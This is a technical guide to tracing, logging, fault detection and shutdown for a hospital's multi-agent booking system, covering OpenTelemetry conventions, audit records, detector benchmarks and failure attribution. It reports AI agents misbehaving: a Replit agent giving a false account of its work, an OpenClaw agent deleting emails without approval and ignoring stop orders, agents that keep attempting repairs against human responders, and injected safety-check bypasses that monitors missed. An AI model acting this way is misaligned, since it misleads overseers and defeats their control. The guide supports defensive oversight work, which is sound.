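When the coordinator delegates to the records agent, the header works like this:

1. The coordinator's harness opens a span for the delegation and sends that span's identifier with the message, along with the trace identifier.
2. The records agent's harness keeps the trace identifier and opens its own span, with the coordinator's span as the parent.
3. When the records agent looks up the file, its harness sends the same trace identifier to the lookup server, but now names its own span as the parent.

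The harnesses should do this without involving the models, since a model might drop or miscopy a 32-character number.

If one program fails to pass the identifier on, the next one starts a new trace, and the request splits into two unconnected trees. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes this as a known problem with MCP, where the agent produced one trace and the tool server another. To fix this, both sides need to use the W3C format. The hospital's lookup server runs as a child program and receives no HTTP headers, so the harness has to put the identifiers in the MCP message itself.

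The hospital can also send its trace identifier to the insurer. It won't receive the insurer's spans in return, but staff at the two organisations could later match their records. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider a harder case, in which privacy rules or system boundaries have separated an answer from its logs, leaving only the text. They propose building provenance into the system from the start, because methods that assign responsibility by reading a full trace don't work in this case.

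### The tree for one appointment

The operation names below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and its later versions. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other monitoring data, and supplies software to produce that data. Its conventions set shared names so that tools from different companies can read the same data.

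```
invoke_workflow patient_request
└─ invoke_agent coordinator
   ├─ chat                             asks for booking requirements
   ├─ invoke_agent records
   │  ├─ chat
   │  ├─ execute_tool lookup_record
   │  └─ chat                          MRI, 40 minutes, within 3 weeks
   ├─ chat
   ├─ execute_tool find_slot           Tuesday is free
   ├─ chat                             asks about payment
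   ├─ invoke_agent insurance
   │  ├─ chat
   │  ├─ invoke_agent insurer          remote; no spans from inside
   │  └─ chat
   ├─ chat
   ├─ execute_tool move_appointment    Thursday to Tuesday
   ├─ chat
   ├─ invoke_agent messaging
   │  ├─ chat
   │  ├─ execute_tool send_text
   │  └─ chat
   └─ chat                             answer for the website
```

The comments on the right are not part of the spans. To investigate the missing appointment, staff would open the `move_appointment` span first. If it contains an error, the text to the patient should not have gone out. If the move succeeded, the fault is probably in the calendar or at the desk.

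Each operation has its own main attributes:

| Operation | What the span covers | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_workflow` | A sequence that the developer fixed in advance, here the website's steps around the coordinator | Name of the workflow |
| `invoke_agent` | One agent's work on a task | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier |
| `chat` | One model call | Provider; model requested; model that answered; input and output tokens; why the model stopped |
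| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name; identifier of the call |
| `create_agent` | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service | Agent's name, identifier and version |

A failed operation also needs an error type. The conventions use separate attributes for the model requested and the model used because a provider may map a general model name to a specific dated version. If the coordinator starts mixing up dates one morning, the second attribute can show whether the provider switched versions overnight.

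*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that adds separate spans for sending and receiving each message between agents. If a message is lost, the trace has a send span without a matching receive span. An `invoke_agent` span alone might show only that a delegation went unanswered.

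### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry had not stabilised these names as of June 2026, so dashboards and alerts built around them may need updating. The project's own pages gave their status as "Development", although Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, announced that month that the project had stabilised them. In June, version 1.42.0 moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository so that the group in charge could work at its own pace, as Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explains.

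*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository still marks the conventions as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Datadog's monthly highlights through October mention no stable release either, though they could have left one out. Shah's article also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the standard, although version 1.37 had already replaced it with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

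Greptime still considers it reasonable to build on the conventions, because the core concepts have settled, though the names may change. But the data needs checking. Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, described teams that believed they were sending data in the version 1.37 format but were sending an older or non-standard one. Rival conventions also use incompatible names for the same things, according to an abstract for Open Source Summit Europe (2026). This should improve, because the creator of one rival, OpenInference, donated it to OpenTelemetry in June, according to a post on Dynatrace Community. Until then, the hospital can translate all names in one place before storing the spans, and save the version of the conventions with them.

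### Whether to record the content

Tracing software that follows the conventions normally does not record what the agents read and wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the default data includes model names, token counts and durations, but not prompts or tool arguments. Developers have to opt in to recording those, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that messages are likely to contain personal data.

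The default protects patients but can hide the cause of a failure. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, describes a system in which an "Advocate" and a "Skeptic" each wrote a brief and another agent combined them. The Advocate's searches each returned three or four solid data points. The Skeptic used search terms that matched the data poorly and got back a single generic result, so the final answer favoured the Advocate. The developer found the cause only by reading the tool outputs at each step, which a trace without content would have left out.

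The conventions also let a builder store content separately and put only a reference to it on the span. Greptime notes that anyone with access to the traces can see content stored on the spans, and that the specification recommends separate storage for sensitive data. This suits the hospital because an engineer investigating slow replies needs to see how long each step took but doesn't need to see diagnoses. The hospital can give the few people who need the text separate permission to read it.

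### What the tree leaves out

A trace that records full content may still not explain why an agent acted as it did. Mills (2026) warns in *Multi-agent observability* that a trace that fully covers one agent can only partly cover a system in which agents share memory and tools.

If the hospital let agents keep notes, for example, one of them might save "knee scans need no insurance check" on Monday, and the coordinator might read it on Wednesday while helping another patient. The two runs have different trace identifiers, so nothing in Wednesday's tree leads back to Monday's. To connect them, the memory store has to save the writer's trace and span identifiers with each note, and the reader's span has to list the notes that the agent received. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to spans in other traces, and these links are a convenient place for this information.

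The tree also doesn't reliably show where an agent's permission came from. The coordinator's span is the parent of the records agent's span, but the permission to open file 4711 came from the patient's login. Neither the attributes for invoking an agent nor llmmas-otel's main attributes include a field for the person who made the request, the token, or the person who approved it.

Both also lack a field for the policy version. Suppose that in June the hospital reduces how long a staff confirmation stays valid from 15 minutes to five. An auditor who applies the June rule to a cancellation from May could wrongly conclude that the policy engine made a mistake.

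Agents can disagree about the facts even when every span is marked successful. For example, the coordinator might move the scan to Tuesday after the insurance agent asked about Thursday. Software can compare the dates if both messages have a date field, but some beliefs never appear in a message. *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied such beliefs in a simulated medical case where agents shared a patient record and one agent held the true laboratory results. Its framework replays a recorded conversation and, outside that conversation, asks each agent what it believes and why. It also inserts new evidence to test whether those beliefs change.

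This could help the hospital investigate a particular case. It is less suitable as a routine record, because every question requires a model call and the answer is new text that may not match what led to the original action.

### A minimum record for each action

The enforcement point can fill most of these gaps by writing one extra record for every action it checks. It already has the necessary information, and its record is more reliable than the agent's own account, which may be false, as the Replit agent's was.

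| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person or system that started the run, and how they logged in |
| Who acted? | The agent, its version, and the chain of delegations that led to it |
| With what authority? | The token's identifier, subject, scope and expiry, but never the token itself |
| Who approved? | The person, the time and the exact action they confirmed, or a note that no approval was necessary |
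| Under which rule? | The policy's name and version, the facts it used and the verdict |
| What happened? | The operation, its target and its result |
| What else belongs to it? | Trace and span identifiers, and any memory entries the agent had read |

For the urgent scan that patient 4711 cancelled, the record could look like this:

```
time:       10:09:41     trace: a07b...19e4    span: 33f1...c80a
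asked:      patient 4711, website login
acted:      coordinator, version 3.2, delegated by nobody
authority:  token t-6620, subject 4711, own appointments, until 10:14
action:     cancel appointment S88
rule:       calendar-change, version 14
facts:      S88 belongs to 4711; S88 is urgent
approved:   staff member 207, 10:09:12, cancellation of S88
verdict:    allow
result:     cancelled
```

The attempt at 10:02, which the engine put on hold, gets its own record. Refused attempts also need records, because without them an agent that tried fifty times to open another patient's file would look the same as one that never tried.

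The harness should write the verdict to the log before it runs the call and add the result afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the log will contain a cancellation without a result, and staff will know to check the calendar. If the harness can't write to the log, it should refuse to run calls that are hard to undo.

### How many spans to keep

The tree above has 22 spans. If the hospital also traces its own controls, the same request produces 64.

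| What the spans record | Number |
|---|---|
| The request, four agents, twelve model calls, and five calls to tools or outside services | 22 |
| Policy decisions on the eight actions | 8 |
| Token exchanges for those actions | 8 |
| Budget reservations for the model calls | 12 |
| Format checks on three delegations and three replies | 6 |
| Two spans inside the hospital's own servers for each of four tool calls | 8 |
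| **Total** | **64** |

At 64 spans per run, 10,000 runs a day produce 640,000 spans. If a span without content takes one kilobyte, the hospital stores about 640 megabytes a day, or 234 gigabytes a year. Recording 20 kilobytes of content for each of the 120,000 daily model calls would add 2.4 gigabytes a day.

Large systems reduce such volumes by sampling, or keeping only some of the traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering it at 1,000 or more traces per second and avoiding it at a few tens of small traces per second or fewer. The hospital averages 0.12 traces per second. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling agent calls at any volume. The hospital should keep everything, but a builder with a thousand times as many runs would have 640 million spans a day and might have to choose which traces to keep.

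**Sampling before the run**, or head sampling, uses only the trace identifier to decide which traces to keep, for example 5% of them. Making the decision this way takes little computation and no storage. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends that every later program follow the first one's decision, because otherwise some traces will have missing branches. The drawback is that the decision is made before anyone knows which runs will go wrong. If ten runs in a day fail, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

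**Sampling after the run**, or tail sampling, holds the spans until the run ends, then applies rules such as keeping every trace with an error, a long delay or a refused action, plus a small random share of the rest. In an example configuration from Datadog, this cut the exported volume by about 98%. The example counts requests, errors and durations before discarding any spans, so the totals remain accurate. Tail sampling makes the system more complicated, because it must hold large amounts of data and bring all the spans of a trace to the same machine.

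Agents make tail sampling harder in two more ways. A sampler usually waits a fixed time, often less than a minute, before deciding whether to keep a run. The urgent cancellation was on hold for seven minutes, so the sampler would have decided before the nurse picked up the phone. The rules also select runs that look wrong, so a run like Sentry's, where every call succeeded, would be kept only if it fell in the random share.

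Action records should be exempt from sampling, even if spans are sampled. They are small, and an auditor who asks about a particular cancellation needs the record of that cancellation, which sampling might have discarded.

### Personal data in the log

A full log of the records agent's work duplicates the hospital's medical files, often with weaker protection than the original. The safest approach is to record only what someone will need and use redaction only as a backup.

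Redaction can fail without a visible error. In August 2026, Datadog reported a bug in OpenTelemetry's redaction software, which applied its patterns in an unpredictable order. When two patterns matched overlapping parts of a value, the part it masked could change from run to run, so some private values may have stayed readable. The developers have fixed the bug, but a single test before the fix could easily have passed. The hospital should therefore also search its stored logs regularly for planted false data.

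Another common measure is to replace text with a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the text but that can't be converted back. llmmas-otel stores a hash of each message, which lets an investigator check whether two agents saw the same text. It also stores a short preview, which the hospital should turn off because the first line of a message may contain a name. Hashes protect short values poorly. For example, a computer can hash all 10,000 possible four-digit patient numbers in well under a second to find a match. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, prevents this as long as the key stays out of the log.

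Some records should also be kept longer than others. The hospital might delete prompts and messages after 30 days, which leaves time to investigate complaints, and keep action records for several years. It should also log every access to the content store, since staff who read agents' prompts are reading patients' files.

### Making changes to the log visible

A log is weak evidence if the people or agents under investigation could have edited it. Agents should therefore have no direct access to it, and the harness should be able to add entries but not change them. An administrator may still be able to. A hash chain makes such changes visible by including the previous entry's hash in the next one. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

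*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

If somebody changes entry 500, its hash and every later hash no longer match the stored ones. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate those hashes or delete the last hundred entries. To catch this, the hospital can send the latest hash every few minutes to a system the administrator can't change.

The hospital can delete personal data without breaking the permanent chain if the chain holds keyed hashes of the messages rather than the messages themselves, which are kept in the content store. When the hospital deletes a message, its hash remains and the chain still verifies. The action records in the chain should refer to patients by code, with the list matching codes to names stored elsewhere, so that the hospital can also remove a patient's name.

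The chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the harness recorded every action. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The hospital can compare the log with independent records. If the calendar's history contains 412 changes by the coordinator on one day and the log has 409, three changes either bypassed the check or went unrecorded.

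### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which it defines by a list of uses and of regulated products. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring after its release. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (who develop the system or put their name on it) and deployers (who use it) to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

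These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the Act, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An appointment system is probably not high-risk merely because a hospital runs it. It could become high-risk if the agents began to rank emergency patients, because emergency triage is listed as a high-risk use. It could also become high-risk if part of the system qualified as a medical device. A hospital that built such a system for its own use would generally have the duties of both provider and deployer.

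Article 12 lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, and it does not mention hash chains or complete prompts. The minimum record above is therefore one way to meet the Act's purposes, not a required format. If the system becomes high-risk, the hospital should get legal advice before deleting prompts after 30 days, because a regulator might consider them part of the logs that the hospital must keep for six months.

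## Detecting faults and finding where they began

A trace is useful once somebody knows which run to open. A patient at the radiology desk led the hospital to the run behind the missing Tuesday appointment. Nobody there can read 10,000 traces a day to find the other runs that went wrong, so software has to pick them out.

### Three separate questions

Staff first need to know whether anything is wrong with a run, and they need to know quickly if they are to stop anything. They then need to know what kind of fault it is, because that determines the response. They can wait if an insurer is slow to reply, for example, but should not wait if a record is corrupted. Finally, the developer who repairs the system needs to know which agent caused the fault and at which step, though often not until the next day.

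The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) defines the search for the source of a failure only for runs that an earlier test has judged faulty. Testing first matters in practice because a model asked "which step caused the failure?" about a fault-free trace may well name a step anyway.

Even detecting a fault is harder in agent systems than in ordinary software. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program raises an error where it fails, but an agent can fail silently, and a bad early decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. In *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), agents built on five models attempted escape-room puzzles. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the agents' faulty actions occurred in puzzles they still solved, so checking only the result would have missed those faults.

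### Detectors in order of cost

Fixed thresholds and counters need almost no compute. The harness raises an alert when a call returns an error, when a tool takes more than ten seconds, or when an agent calls the same tool with the same input three times. These checks catch failed tools, slow services and simple loops, but they miss well-formed wrong answers and loops in which the model changes one word of its query each time. Shah and Kathrotia recommend running such deterministic checks first and calling a model only for what they can't settle. In their tests, the deterministic checks added only microseconds.

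Comparing a run with normal runs takes a little more work, because the hospital has to keep statistics for each kind of request. Moving a knee scan normally takes twelve model calls and eight actions, so a run with forty calls is worth checking even if every call succeeded. This method detects unusual length, cost and destinations, but it misses faults that don't change any of these. It also flags runs that are unusual only because the patient's request is complicated.

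Run length predicts failure so well that it can make more sophisticated detectors look better than they are. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored detectors on 376 runs of coding agents and 660 runs of customer service agents. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detectors reached 0.85 on the coding runs and 0.67 on the customer service runs. Using information about how steps depended on each other seemed to add 0.147 on the coding runs, but this gain disappeared when Zhao and colleagues controlled for run size more flexibly. On the customer service runs, a gain of about 0.045 remained either way.

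Detectors also need time to detect a change. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compares a detector that uses information from earlier steps with one that doesn't, on 1,002 runs with planted faults. The detector with memory had a detection rate 9 percentage points higher when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points higher when at least nine steps remained. The hospital's workers usually finish after two model calls, so adding memory to their detector would help little.

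A third kind of detector looks for anomalies in a graph whose nodes are the agents' outputs and whose edges are the messages between them. According to *SAIGuard* (2026), some of these detectors learn to reconstruct normal graphs and flag whatever they reconstruct badly, and others flag agents whose messages differ from their neighbours'. Either might detect the records agent writing directly to the messaging agent. But the hospital permits so few connections that a rule rejecting all others would work better here. Graph detectors are better suited to large groups of peers.

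*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in these detection methods. An attacker can word a malicious message so that it looks ordinary, and the graph methods assume that agents act in step, which real agents rarely do. Xu and colleagues instead read the models' internal activations, which the hospital can't do with a model it uses through a provider.

Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors, including graph methods and language models. The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples and did poorly on subtle faults, and their performance varied with the model behind the agents. A hospital that trains a detector and then upgrades its agents' model should therefore test the detector again.

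Comparing goals and beliefs requires richer records. For each goal an agent states, MI9 records how often each kind of event normally occurs and measures how far current behaviour departs from that. This would flag a coordinator that keeps asking insurance questions when it is still supposed to be moving an appointment. MI9 treats such drift as a reason to look closer, not as a violation, since agents also change their methods for good reasons. For beliefs, the harness can check that the date in the insurance question matches the date in the calendar. This check catches disagreements but not errors that all the agents share, like the belief in a lost contact list that spread through one group.

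MI9 reports detecting 99.81% of violations, with a false positive rate of 0.0121%, on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model. A false positive rate is usually the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless cases, but MI9 divides by the number of detections, so its rate can't be used to predict how many false alarms would occur in a day of mostly healthy runs.

The most expensive detector is a language model that reads the trace. It could in principle catch any fault that leaves evidence in the text, including kinds that nobody wrote a rule for.

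### What AgentChaosBench found

AgentChaosBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, tests how well models do this. It uses five applications, including the database assistant described earlier, with five inputs each. Every input ran once normally and once with each of ten faults, producing 275 traces. Interceptors between the agents and their tools, models, safety checks and partners created the faults, for example by delaying a reply or overriding a refusal. Zhang and colleagues then removed all signs of the injection from the traces.

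Five language models ranked the possible faults for each trace zero-shot, that is, without worked examples or special training. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the 250 faulty traces, compared with 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% of the 225 traces whose fault had a location, and got both the fault and the component right in 22%.

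The next table shows how often the right fault was among a model's first three guesses, out of 25 traces per fault.

| Injected fault | Sign in the trace | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | Error status | 25 | 24 |
| Delegation times out | Error status | 20 | 23 |
| Slow delegation | About 15 extra seconds, often masked | 13 | 7 |
| Slow tool | About 15 extra seconds | 9 | 11 |
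| Loop | Three or more identical calls | 6 | 2 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Unexpected tool and data | 5 | 3 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized response fills the context | Output over 1.3 times the normal size | 1 | 0 |
| Tool output corrupted | Content differs from a normal run | 5 | 4 |
| Safety check bypassed | "Pass" for a forbidden request | 1 | 1 |
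| No fault | Recognised as healthy | 24 | 22 |

The results for loops are the most surprising. Zhang and colleagues had checked that every loop trace contained at least three identical calls, and the summaries the models read included a repeat count. A simple counter would have found all 25 loops, but DeepSeek-v4-pro found two. The counter would need some tuning, since one trace also contained 1,591 identical, harmless requests from a framework polling its own event queue.

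A duration threshold fails for slow delegations because a delegation's span includes everything the worker does, and the worker's own time varies. With an injected delay of about 15 seconds each time, delegations ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than in the normal run. The hospital should time individual tool calls instead.

No model found more than one of the 25 bypassed safety checks. The trace contains a "pass", and a reader who doesn't know that the policy required a refusal can't tell a forged pass from a real one. The hospital can find these bypasses more easily because its action records contain the facts and the policy version behind each verdict, so a second program can apply the rule again and compare the results. This works unless the recorded facts are also wrong.

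Price is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. The full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens, so Zhang and colleagues also made a shorter version of each, with one line per span. Running DeepSeek-v4-pro on all 275 short versions cost $1.91, compared with $16.45 for the full traces, and accuracy was about the same. At those prices, 10,000 traces would cost about $69 in the short version and $598 in the full one.

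### When a reference run helps

Zhang and colleagues also gave some of the models a normal run of the same input for comparison. With it, Qwen3-14B's detection rate rose by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and by 35 for slow tools. Some models also got better at spotting calls or tasks sent to the wrong place. All these faults are departures from a normal size, duration or destination.

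The reference did not improve detection of bypassed safety checks, because the check also returns "pass" in a normal run on a harmless input. With the reference, detection of corrupted output fell by 5 to 15 points. Two healthy runs can differ in wording, and the models could not tell a corrupted answer from one that was only worded differently.

A live system has no normal run of the same request to compare against, and the hospital can't create one by moving the patient's appointment again. It can compare the run with typical runs of the same kind, though this will probably help less. It doesn't need a model to compare size and duration.

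The benchmark has only 25 traces per fault, so the difference between three and five successes means little. All the agents ran on one modest model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the readers did not include the strongest models of late 2026. When Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, its first guess changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy barely changed. The results are good evidence that a builder shouldn't trust a general model's diagnosis of a trace. They don't show how well a purpose-built detector could do, because the study tested no rule-based detector and no reader trained for the task.

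### Which agent, and which step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure a research problem of its own. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, each labeled with the responsible agent and step. The best of three early methods found the right step in 14.2% of cases.

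Most of this research defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Counterfactual replay tests for that step by changing a step and rerunning what follows. For example, if a patient's forty-minute scan ends up in a twenty-minute slot and the radiology desk turns her away, an engineer can correct an earlier step and rerun the booking to see whether the scan gets a long enough slot.

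| Step | What happened | If only this step is corrected and the rest runs again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records agent reports a twenty-minute scan | Coordinator looks for forty minutes and finds a slot: success |
| 2 | Coordinator picks a twenty-minute slot | Coordinator picks a longer slot: success |
| 3 | Messaging agent texts the wrong entrance | Patient finds the right door, but the slot is still too short: failure |

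The replay starts at step 1 and stops when it gets a success, so it attributes the failure to the records agent. Step 3 was a real mistake, but it didn't cause the failure. Staff would look first at the calendar, which would lead them only to step 2.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated this procedure. A language model that had the correct answer proposed a correction for each step in turn. The researchers also introduced errors into single steps of successful runs, so they knew in advance which step was responsible. They used over 2,000 failures labelled in these two ways to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to identify the responsible step from the trace alone. In one of their cases, the agents named the wrong region as having the highest sales. The failure began when a web agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, although it seemed to come from a coding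 error at step 6.

Several methods followed in 2026. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activations of an open model as it processes the trace. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompts five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find where the fault began. The short traces in Who&When average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

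| Method | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer-8B, without the correct answer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Five recent models, Zheng and colleagues | 43–52% | 25–39% |

The recent models found the right agent more often, in 57% to 82% of cases. Their percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long traces, so a four-point difference on the long traces would amount to a single trace. Even so, every method in the table misses the right step in most long traces.

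Much higher scores have been reported on easier data. ReCast scored 91% on *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting an error. ReCast had been trained on the same kind of injected errors, and it scored between 27% and 45% on failures that arose naturally.

A more complete record of a run may help locate faults more than a better method of analysing it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with the agents' inputs as well as their outputs. Its main method found the right step in 17% of cases when given only the outputs, and in 30% when also given the inputs and a description of the system. Re-running parts of the system raised that to 33%. These results are a reason to keep prompts in the restricted store for a while, despite the privacy risk.

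There may also be no single right answer. If the hospital had an agent to compare scan lengths, Chen and colleagues would blame that agent for missing the error, because the run could still be recovered until that check. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes listing several plausible causes with reasons. A list is also more useful to a developer. On one part of Chen and colleagues' collection, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 36% of cases but in its top five in 78%.

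### Reading a trace and testing a cause

Most of these methods read a finished trace and infer what would have happened if a step had been different. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) presents AgentLocate, which adds independent evaluators to check the first model's answer, but they read the same trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to change the suspected cause, rerun the agent from that point, and report what happens. Their objection is sound for claims about causes, but a plausible guess can still help a developer who only wants a place to start looking.

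*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) runs such tests without needing a correct answer to substitute. It has the same model repeat one decision many times and measures how often the bad outcome follows. In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a planted demand for a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay, pays, and writes a confirmation. The payment call only carries out the decision before it. Repeating an early step also repeats every random choice after it, so harmless early steps can seem important. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. Shah has validated the method only on small artificial cases with known causes.

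A replay must also restore the original situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each snapshot several times. The copies agreed with each other in all 24 test states, but differed from the original run in 9 of them when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and saving it removed the differences. A builder should compare a replay with the original run, since copies can all be wrong in the same way. The hospital also has to replay against a copy of its calendar and a dummy phone service, or each test will text the patient again.

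### Nine true alerts and a hundred false ones

Suppose 0.1% of the hospital's 10,000 daily runs are faulty, and a detector catches 90% of faulty runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy ones. The detector flags nine of the ten faulty runs. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 healthy runs, so only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts, or about 8%, are true.

In general, if a share *p* of runs is faulty, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is

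*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Detector catches every fault | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Two such detectors must agree, and their errors are independent | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| 5% of runs are faulty | 450 | 95 | 83% |

Reducing false alarms changes the share far more than catching the last fault does. The fourth row is optimistic because two models reading the same trace will often make the same mistake. A counter and a comparison of dates are more likely to fail independently.

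This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because they contain so many faults. About 20% of the actions in Ma and colleagues' detector test were faulty, and with that share of faults, 96% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. AgentChaosBench has only 25 healthy traces. Qwen3-14B did not label one of them healthy, and DeepSeek-v4-pro did not label three of them healthy. At those rates, the hospital would get about 400 and 1,200 false alerts a day, respectively, but 25 traces are too few to estimate the rates reliably. Even if a detector made no errors on them, its true false alarm rate could still be 11%. The hospital has to measure the rate on its own traffic before it lets a detector stop anything.

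### What should block and what should prompt a review

If each alert takes five minutes to check, 109 alerts take nine hours. Blocking all 109 runs automatically would save that time but interrupt 100 healthy requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm in each case. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are true, *L* the harm if a faulty run continues, and *W* the harm of stopping a healthy one. Blocking is better than letting the run continue when

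*qL* > (1 − *q*)*W*.

With 9 true alerts for every 100 false ones, *L* has to be more than 11 times *W*. A two-minute hold on a text message that might contain a diagnosis easily passes this test, but abandoning an urgent scan request because it took an unusual number of steps doesn't.

Timing matters too. A block has to come before the action, so a detector that needs the finished trace can only prompt a review. For the hospital, this suggests the following:

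| Signal | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A call breaks a written policy or would exceed the budget | Block | The rule itself defines the violation |
| Third identical call to a tool | Refuse the repeat and explain why | Seldom wrong, and the agent can try something else |
| A second program reaches a different policy verdict | Block further changes by that agent and call a person | A healthy system should almost never produce this |
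| Two agents' dates disagree before a booking | Hold the booking and check | The delay is short |
| Unusual length, message pattern or drift | Review | Many healthy runs look like this |
| A model suspects a fault in the trace | Review; hold only an action that is hard to undo | Too many false alerts |
| A model names the responsible step | Give it to the developer as a lead | Often wrong |

Reviewers should record whether each alert was true, because the detectors that Ma and colleagues tested depended heavily on labelled examples. These reviews won't cover the runs that no detector flagged. Recent laboratory and government reports found that monitors missed some model behaviour, and in the example above, one of the 9,891 runs left unflagged each day is faulty. Reading a random 100 of those runs each day would find a faulty one about every three months. The hospital will hear about most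 of the missed faults from patients first, so the radiology desk needs a way to link a complaint to the trace of the request it concerns.

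## Stopping, isolating and recovering

Suppose one of the hospital's alerts is true. Since a model upgrade that morning, the coordinator has been moving appointments for patients who only asked when their appointment was. The policy engine allows every move, because each appointment belongs to the patient who wrote in and none is urgent. At 14:00 an engineer ends the coordinator's process, but the system keeps moving appointments.

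### What is still running

Ending a process stops one program. Other things can carry on its work:

| What remains | In the hospital | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued messages | Forty requests are waiting for the next copy of the coordinator | Pause delivery |
| Delegated tasks | The messaging agent is still texting patients about their new dates | Cancel each task, or block outgoing texts |
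| Scheduled jobs | A job will retry the failed moves at 15:00 | Disable it in the scheduler |
| Background programs | A script that the harness started earlier is still working through a list | End every program that the harness started |
| Valid credentials | Tokens from before 14:00 still open the calendar | Revoke them, or wait for them to expire |
| Automatic restarts | Monitoring software starts a new coordinator within seconds | Turn off restarts before ending the process |

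Engineers set up automatic restarts so that crashed programs come back without help, which makes the restarts easy to forget. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) predicts a worse version of this problem, in which some teams let AI agents repair outages on their own and human responders in a bad outage may have to fight agents that keep attempting repairs that fail. Builders who use repair agents should make sure that the stop order covers those agents too.

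### Two stops that came late

In February 2026 an agent built on OpenClaw began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, although she had told it to ask before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she sent repeated commands to stop, then had to terminate the agent on the Mac mini that hosted it. In messages quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and that it went on "until I killed all the processes on the host".

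According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction when its harness compacted the conversation. That would explain why the deletions started without approval, but not why the agent ignored the new orders to stop that she sent after the compaction. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have read them and continued. In both cases, the stop order was only another message to the model. To stop the agent, Yue had to run to the computer and intervene there directly.

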